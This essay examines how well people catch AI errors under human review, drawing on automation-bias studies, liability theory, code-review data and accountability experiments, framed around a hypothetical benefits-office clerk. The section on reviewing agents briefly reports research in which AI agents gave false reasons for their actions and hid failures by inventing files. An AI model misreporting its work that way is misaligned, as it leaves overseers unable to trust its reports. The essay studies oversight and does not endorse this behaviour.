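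### How much a clerk has to lose

The manager might try to overcome all this with a more frightening threat. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), the standard analysis of threats, treats an offence as a choice that people make when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time differently. Raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, and since catching offenders is expensive, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous punishment. For people who dislike risk, as most clerks with rent to pay probably do, increasing the punishment by a given percentage deters more than increasing the chance of conviction by the same percentage.

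Fear of dismissal can deter the clerk from choosing to skip a check, but it can't prevent an oversight he makes while looking properly, because he doesn't choose to miss an error. The manager would rather send one stern email than trace thousands of letters, but he can't keep raising the punishment to make up for poor records, because he can fire the clerk only once.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes the same limit for people who can't pay for all the harm they cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000. In Shavell's model, when people are liable for any accident they cause, those who own less take less care, and those who own very little take none. If losing his job would cost the clerk the equivalent of $30,000, he has no more to fear from a letter that gets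 a family evicted than from one that does a third as much damage. A temporary worker in his last week has almost nothing to lose. The office could raise L by paying its clerks more than they could earn elsewhere, but it would then be spending money to make the threat work.

Shavell also shows that the rule for punishing people can matter as much as the size of the penalty. Under strict liability, someone pays whenever he causes harm, however careful he was, so care only makes the penalty less likely. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he took less than proper care, so taking proper care removes the penalty entirely. This gives him a stronger incentive, and he may take proper care even if his assets are worth less than the harm he could cause.

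In the benefits office, it would matter a lot whether clerks were fired for missing errors or for skipping checks. Suppose a clerk faces 15 errors a day for 250 working days, and the office traces one missed error in 1,000 to him and fires him for it. If he catches half of the errors, he has about an 85 per cent chance of losing his job within the year. If he works much harder and catches 70 per cent, the chance is still about 68 per cent. He might reasonably decide that he will be fired anyway and start looking for another job. Suppose instead that the office fires clerks only for skipping a required check, such as comparing the income in the letter with the applicant's payslip. Then he can protect his job by doing the check, and a modest threat may be enough to make him do it.

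A negligence rule, however, requires someone to observe how much care the user took. Obidzinski and Oytana exclude the rule from their model because nobody can observe the user's mental effort. An office can record that the clerk opened the payslip and kept it open for 20 seconds, but not whether he was paying attention.

### Where the threat should work

In the model, the threat of dismissal works best when the clerk is hardly trying, the check is easy and the office can trace missed errors to him. Suppose the clerk has been approving every letter unread. The system often copies the wrong income from a payslip in the same file, and comparing the two numbers takes ten seconds. The office records who approved each letter, and an applicant who gets too little money is likely to complain. The first bit of effort then catches many errors, so d′ is large, and q is high enough for the clerk to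 care. He has little reason to reject good letters, because he is matching two numbers rather than looking for anything suspicious. If the threat gets him to catch half of the errors instead of none, with false overrides at 1 per cent, total errors in the worked example fall from 500 to 345.

The threat of dismissal helps only if it changes what the clerk does. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the user of an AI system liable can be desirable only when it leads the user to check. When the system is accurate enough to use without checking, they find it better to make the developer liable, because that gives the developer a reason to improve it further. Their model also includes the user's reputation and his concern for the people he might harm, which give him a reason to check even when he isn't liable. A clerk who worries about the applicants may already be comparing the payslips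 without being threatened.

The threat also does little to stop a clerk from approving a letter that misapplies the rule on part-time wages if he misunderstands the rule in the same way. He may spend ten minutes checking the letter, terrified of losing his job, and still approve it because it looks right to him.

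## How well do people catch AI errors when they try?

A clerk who approves a wrong letter because it looks right to him shows automation bias, which takes two forms. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. If the draft states the wrong income and the clerk approves it with the correct payslip in the file, he makes a commission error. If the software highlights doubtful figures and he misses a wrong one because it isn't highlighted, he makes an omission error.

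### Following wrong advice

The clearest measurement of commission errors comes from breast screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Every scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

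| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these scans wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the harm. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions, so part of the difference may come from correct suggestions helping them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the simulated system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it did not measure how often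 they would follow it in a screening clinic.

Clinicians have done better with automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and rejected the rest. Patients still received unnecessary drugs in 10 per cent of cases.

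*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a more recent trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version with serious errors planted in its suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones who saw the model's normal suggestions. The course didn't make them immune to the model's errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

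People may be just as bad at resisting wrong advice from other people as from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. If the benefits office replaced its software with a confident but mistaken colleague, the clerk might approve just as many bad letters.

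*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and often no knowledge of them. This suggests that some of the bias in experiments comes from participants who have no reason to check properly. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable can help.

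Reviewers also reject correct AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the West Point military academy did an identification task and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time, and the cadets 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets' training didn't seem to reduce this tendency. In the benefits office, rejecting correct advice would be a false override, so making clerks warier of the software may solve only half of the problem.

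### Missing what the system did not flag

Omission errors are harder to notice, because nothing on the screen is wrong. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI hadn't flagged them.

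This experiment includes a comparison with unaided reading, which makes the fall more convincing than the one in Dratsch's experiment. But it had only ten readers and deliberately included more AI errors than they would normally see. It also complicates the idea that software can help the clerk by marking the letters it is unsure about. He will probably read the marked letters more carefully and the others less so, and whether the office gains depends on how many of the letters with errors the software marks.

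### Errors the reviewer cannot recognise

Even a clerk who reads everything may be unable to tell that a letter is wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people recruited online ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. They caught 82 per cent of planted errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. Although the rules about which emissions counted were at the bottom of every screen, participants caught only 31 per cent of the errors that required applying them, fewer than the half they would have caught by guessing at random.

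They also spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so the errors don't seem to have made them stop and think. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI a week earlier missed more errors than sceptical participants did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best and were limited by the difficulty of the task, although the bonus was only 75 pence.

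The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting it takes effort. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68 per cent against 66). The extra work made people less willing to reject any figure, and whether that is good or bad depends on whether missing an error or rejecting a correct figure does more harm.

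*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than when they worked without help.

Sometimes the reviewer understands the rules but lacks the information to catch errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they have little chance to judge how well the model works across a whole hospital.

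The same was true of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for additional care. It used past medical spending to measure illness, and because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In the benefits office, a clerk who approves letters one by one could miss that the software underpays people with two jobs by a few pounds each. A colleague who compared average payments by type of applicant might spot the error within a month.

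### Fading attention and fading skill

Better software gives the clerk less reason to check its work, and may also make him less able to. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators of more capable systems get less practice, and so are less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this to AI and quotes programmers who say supervising it makes their work "stultifying".

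Attention plausibly fades when AI errors are rare, but the experiments above barely test this because errors were common in them. Dratsch's radiologists got a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, and Beck and colleagues scored their participants on seven figures, four of which were wrong. If the benefits software made one error in 1,000 letters, a clerk who read 300 a day would meet a bad one once or twice in a working week. Beck and colleagues did test whether early impressions lull people, by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference in how people handled the next seven. However, the whole task took about nine minutes, which is too short to show much about a clerk's attention in his third month.

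Some direct evidence on loss of skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced software to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the software. Van Zyl considers this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious, because the study had no comparison group and the patients may have differed between the two periods. That caution seems right, although a fall of this size in three months would be alarming if other hospitals saw it too.

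Clerks at the benefits office need to know how to write a letter in order to check one. An experienced clerk who only reads drafts may slowly forget the less common rules. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people who use AI from the start may never learn the task well enough to supervise it. The problem could therefore get worse as older clerks retire.

### More output than people can read

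Software that drafts faster also gives reviewers more to check. Researchers disagree about whether hurrying makes people rely on a machine more. Van Zyl says that time pressure makes automation bias more common, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites studies with conflicting results. The effect of hurrying on the amount of review is clearer, because software companies keep detailed records of reviews.

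*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of them were labelled as written by AI. Some of the increase had other causes, and the paper's main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The company was an unusually favourable setting because it placed no limit on AI spending.

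The total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half were still approved without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of changes covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

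The number of changes that went without human review grew faster than their share of all changes. For every 100 changes developers submitted in early 2025, about 11 went without human review. By April 2026, developers were submitting 310 changes for every 100 they had submitted in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 went without human review, nine times as many.

Yet the code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that disappeared may have caught few problems, or automated reviewers may have caught most of the same ones. Any damage may also take longer to appear than the study lasted. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss many defects, service failures and code that is hard to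 maintain.

Reviewers also did not simply approve AI-written code. It drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review, but He and colleagues found no increase in rounds.

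Evidence on code review in open-source projects is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers, and found that AI-written changes were typically about eight percentage points less likely than other changes to get a human review. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that it reflects who submits AI-written code more than how reviewers treat it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The opposite was true for code that people wrote without AI.

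### Reviewing an agent that takes many steps

A person reviewing an AI agent's work has more to check than the finished letter. In the benefits office, the agent might fetch an applicant's records, read her payslips, choose the rule that applies, calculate the payment, update the database and send the letter. If it gets each of these six steps right 99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, about 6 per cent of applications will contain at least one mistake.

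If the office required the clerk to approve every step, 300 applications a day would bring him 1,800 requests for approval, with 16 seconds for each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking but stop paying attention to what they approve. To judge a step properly, the clerk would also have to remember what the agent had already done, understand its plan and foresee the effects of its next action.

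Alternatively, he could approve only the letter at the end. But if the agent read the payslips from the wrong month, the letter may be consistent with the wrong income, and the agent will already have changed the database. Asking it to summarise its work won't necessarily help. The paper cites research in which agents gave reasons for their actions that weren't the real ones, or hid failures by inventing files or using a different source from the one requested. It also reports that experienced developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed the automated tests.

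The paper also warns of a feedback loop, which it presents as a risk rather than an observed effect. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, a tired clerk's hasty approval counts as a success. The model may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next clerk even less likely to look closely.

People may learn to supervise agents, as they learned when to trust search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act, and following a plan as it unfolds takes much more effort than reading a page. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people won't improve with practice. The paper has no new measurements of how many agent mistakes reviewers catch. It relies mostly on research into earlier kinds of automation and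 on users' reports of their own attention.

### When people and AI do better together

In some jobs, people do better with AI than without it. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Sánchez reports that AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that highlighted possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

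These results are compatible with the eye-tracking experiment, because AI can make readers miss some cancers while helping them find a larger number of others. But both trials compared doctors with AI to doctors without it, whereas the manager of the benefits office claims that adding a clerk makes the software safe enough to use. To support that claim, he needs to know whether the clerk and the software together do better than the software alone.

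A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating things. It also tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines synergy as a person and an AI system together outperforming either alone, and treats this as the most demanding standard for human oversight. It also accepts less ambitious aims, such as spotting bad outputs or taking over when the system reaches its limits.

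Doctors working with GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone in a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews. In the trial, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance, and that AI training or a more collaborative way of working may increase the benefit.

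GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models are much stronger. This could make human review less useful. As models improve, they will probably outperform people at more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that on such tasks, combining the two tended to do worse than using the AI alone.

### What the reviewer needs

Sánchez suggests that AI helped in mammography and colonoscopy because doctors could easily check its output. The software pointed to a spot, and the doctor could look at it. In an open-ended diagnosis, the model gives a conclusion in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, but it fits the results of Beck and colleagues, whose participants caught most swapped digits and missed most misapplied rules.

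Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Comparing the income in a letter with a payslip meets all three conditions if the clerk sees the payslip itself, rather than the software's summary, and can stop the letter when the numbers differ. To catch a misapplied rule about part-time wages, he also has to know the rule, which probably means that he must still decide some applications himself, and he needs few enough letters to have time to apply it. Somebody must also look at the results across many applicants, because some errors are invisible in any single letter.

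He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review, alongside their targets for output, and to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The benefits office could let simple letters go out unread and give the clerk more time for complicated ones. It could also have him calculate the payment before seeing the draft, so that the software's answer couldn't influence his. He would probably catch many more misapplied rules, but the office would be paying him to do work it had bought the software to do.

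## Do people check AI output better when they are held accountable?

Having the clerk work out each payment before he sees the draft would be slow and expensive. Telling him he will have to answer for his mistakes costs almost nothing, and it might plausibly work. People tend to put less effort into a job they share with others, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) suggests that a computer can become another member of the group, so that its user hands over some of the responsibility along with the work. If clerks stop checking for this reason, making one of them clearly answerable for each letter should get him checking again.

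### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

The early experiments used flight simulations. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes one in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka's group told them that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of these on average, while students without it missed only 0.2. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.9 of them on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

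Much like a clerk who has the correct payslip in the file, these students could have caught every error by looking at the gauges, so there was plenty of room for accountability to help. In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this by requiring some participants in a flight simulation to justify their strategies and results. Cummings reports that these participants made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of responsibility give a person a reason to look at the gauges, but a clerk who answers to his manager mainly for approving 300 letters a day has a reason to look at the payslips less.

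*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) also reports an encouraging result. In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that accountability can make up for unreliability. However, the clerk, whose software is wrong in one letter out of 20, gets far fewer reminders to check it than someone whose aid is wrong two times in five.

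Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers reanalyzed the results, though, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported less bias among people who felt accountable. These papers may describe some of the same participants, so they add little independent support.

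Feeling accountable may have made those pilots check. Or careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In that case, the benefits office would gain more from hiring careful clerks than from threatening the ones it has. It is also unclear why the researchers' instruction failed. Perhaps airline pilots already take errors so seriously that being asked to justify themselves adds nothing. A clerk who has been approving letters unread for a year might respond more.

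In most of this research, an experimenter was present as an authority figure, whereas the clerk's manager is usually in another room. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, therefore had 40 people play a game with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would be interviewed afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The two groups differed significantly on three of his 11 measures: how many resources players shared, their own score and their partner's score. The combined score did not clearly change, and neither did players' ratings of how prepared they were to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that the accountable players took more time. So expecting an interview can change how people work with a machine when nobody is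 watching, but sharing resources with a machine is a different skill from catching its mistakes.

### Warning people or telling them they are responsible

Kupfer and colleagues tested two messages that a manager could easily email. They asked 93 people, nearly all students, to act as recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three mistakes per job in a dashboard that scored the applicants' suitability. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification, and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the pages behind the scores.

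Everybody read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that AI had produced the scores, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all the relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

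| Average per participant | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on applicants' chats with a bot, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some of the kinds of checking that Kupfer and colleagues measured, but telling people that they were responsible had no significant effect on any of them. Yet people in the responsibility group agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, rating this 3.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 among those who read only the basic description. A manager who asked his clerks whether his email had made them more careful might also get a misleading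 answer.

Neither message led people to choose significantly better applicants, though the warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did. The task was probably too easy to show much, because every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect of responsibility. Across all participants, those who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better, so checking probably helped.

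Kupfer and colleagues offer another explanation, which comes from the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Research participants expect to be evaluated, so those who read only the basic description may already have felt accountable. That would make the effect of accountability hard to measure in any laboratory, but it would not explain why the warning worked better. Kupfer and colleagues also describe a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it, while having a second crew member made no difference.

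If this holds in the benefits office, the clerk would check more after an email saying the software often misapplies the rule on part-time wages than after one saying he is responsible for every letter. The first email is harder to write because somebody has to find out what the software gets wrong.

### Who is responsible for a diagnosis?

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports the most direct test on professionals using a recent AI model. In December 2025 and January 2026, Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed hospital doctors through a Chinese online research platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group.

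Each doctor worked through ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, that Liu and Wu had adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses matched, the doctor moved on to the next case. If they differed, the doctor could keep the original diagnosis or change it.

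The control group had no rule about responsibility. The other three groups read a statement beforehand on how responsibility was divided between the doctor and the AI's developers, and saw prompts during the cases that reinforced it. The doctor alone was responsible in the full-responsibility group and shared responsibility with the developers in the equal-responsibility group. Under what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, reminders of accountability appeared specifically when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

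The range after each difference in the table is its 95 per cent confidence interval, which shows roughly how large or small the true effect could be. The confidence gap is the difference between how sure doctors were and how often they were right. It is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points | Confidence gap |
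|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Full responsibility, which is close to what the manager of the benefits office has in mind, made almost no difference. The groups were small, so this result does not rule out a loss of nearly nine points or a gain of nearly ten. Even that gain would have left the doctors wrong in about three cases out of ten.

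The results give the manager more support on whether responsibility should be divided. Doctors with full responsibility got ten percentage points more of the diagnoses right than doctors who shared it. That difference was barely statistically significant, and it would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons that Liu and Wu made between groups. The difference in confidence was much clearer, with doctors who had equal responsibility far worse at judging their own accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing the blame may have made these doctors feel less need to question themselves, but they did not measure how responsible anybody felt.

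Only dynamic responsibility produced a clear improvement, apparently not by making doctors more suspicious of the AI. The four groups were about equally accurate before they saw its advice. Afterward, doctors under dynamic responsibility agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control and full-responsibility groups. Doctors who expect to take all the blame may prefer to stick with their own diagnosis. But doctors with equal responsibility also changed their diagnoses more often and ended up the least accurate, so the dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to change.

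This makes the result hard to apply to the benefits office. The manager needs to know how many of the software's errors the clerk would catch, but Liu and Wu measured how often the doctors' final diagnoses were right. Their paper doesn't give GPT-5.2's accuracy on the ten cases, so the gain could have come from rejecting its wrong diagnoses or from accepting more of its correct ones. The dynamic group's confidence gap is also hard to interpret. If Liu and Wu had calculated it case by case, a gap of 0.040 would mean that doctors who got 28 per cent of the cases wrong knew almost perfectly which ones they were. More likely, it is the difference between each doctor's average confidence and average score.

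It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from responsibility. A reminder that appears when two diagnoses differ alerts the doctor to a case worth checking again. A message saying only "please check again" might have worked just as well, but no group received one. The doctors knew which rule applied to them, the patients were hypothetical, and nobody faced a penalty for a wrong answer. Liu and Wu add that doctors might start to ignore the reminders after seeing enough of them.

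The benefits office could copy the dynamic arrangement only if the clerk calculated each payment before reading the draft, because otherwise the software would have no disagreement to detect. Even then, if he and the software made the same mistake about a rule, their answers would match and no reminder would appear before the letter went out.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Researchers can't sack their participants, but they can change what they pay them. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a model of someone who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out her own. Working it out takes effort. If she cares only about her own gain, she accepts the AI's answer whenever

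AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes),

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose that the effort costs her the equivalent of 1p, the stakes are 10p and she would be right 70 per cent of the time. She then accepts the AI's answer as long as it is right at least 60 per cent of the time, even though her own would be better. If a harsher penalty raises the stakes to 20p, she accepts it only when the AI is right at least 65 per cent of the time. A threat therefore helps in this model, but it never removes the problem completely while thinking takes effort.

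Holstein and colleagues propose paying people a bonus for each correct answer they work out themselves. The right amount is the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, or about 1.4p in this example. They tested the idea online on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose to accept the answer or classify the picture themselves.

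One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a fixed bonus of 3p whenever they chose to solve a picture and got it right. A third also earned 3p, plus a bonus of 6p available only for pictures on which the AI had low confidence. Holstein and colleagues call the second scheme static and the third dynamic. The most anyone could earn was £1.80 under all three.

| Result | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
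|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the picture, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer outright. Under the static bonus, however, many clicked the button to solve the picture and then submitted the AI's suggestion. Some presumably agreed with it after looking, but others said they had clicked for the money. The benefits office would have the same problem if it rewarded clerks, or spared them punishment, just for opening the payslip.

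The dynamic bonus did better because it directed people's effort towards the pictures where the AI was likely to be wrong. Still, overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and people finished fewer pictures and reported more mental strain. Holstein and colleagues report the difference in accuracy as highly significant after giving more weight to participants whose results were more precise, but an effect this small would normally be impossible to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each group. The gain of seven points on pictures where people usually beat the AI is more interesting, though it is also modest and needs to be replicated.

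A dynamic bonus also needs software that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. If people make mistakes because the task is hard rather than because they aren't trying, money may not help at all. This may be why Beck and colleagues' bonus had no consistent effect.

### Judging the result or the method

A manager can judge the clerk by how many wrong letters went out (outcome accountability) or by how the clerk checked the letters (process accountability), for example whether the clerk compared the income with the payslip and looked up the rule. Most threats of dismissal concern outcomes, since a wrong letter is usually what gets someone into trouble.

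Psychologists have generally preferred process accountability to outcome accountability. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) lists experiments in which answering for results made people think less carefully or stick with a failing investment. It also quotes Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), who compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. The batter already wants to hit the ball, and the shout doesn't tell him how. Similarly, telling a clerk that he will lose his job if he misapplies the rule on part-time wages doesn't help him understand the rule.

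Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review found that the effect of accountability depended heavily on the circumstances. As Wilkins summarises it, accountability usually helped most when people learned about it before making a decision and did not know who their audience would be. In one of Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave less weight to the first information they received. This might help a clerk who starts from a draft that may be wrong. But people who know what their audience wants can provide that instead. Chang and colleagues give the example of an audience that rewards funny explanations and so gets jokes instead of accurate forecasts. Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience. The clerk knows that his manager bought the software and wants 300 letters approved by the end of the day.

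Kupfer and colleagues think their message about responsibility may have failed because it made people responsible for the decision itself rather than for the process of reaching it. This explanation fits only partly, because the message also said that participants would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

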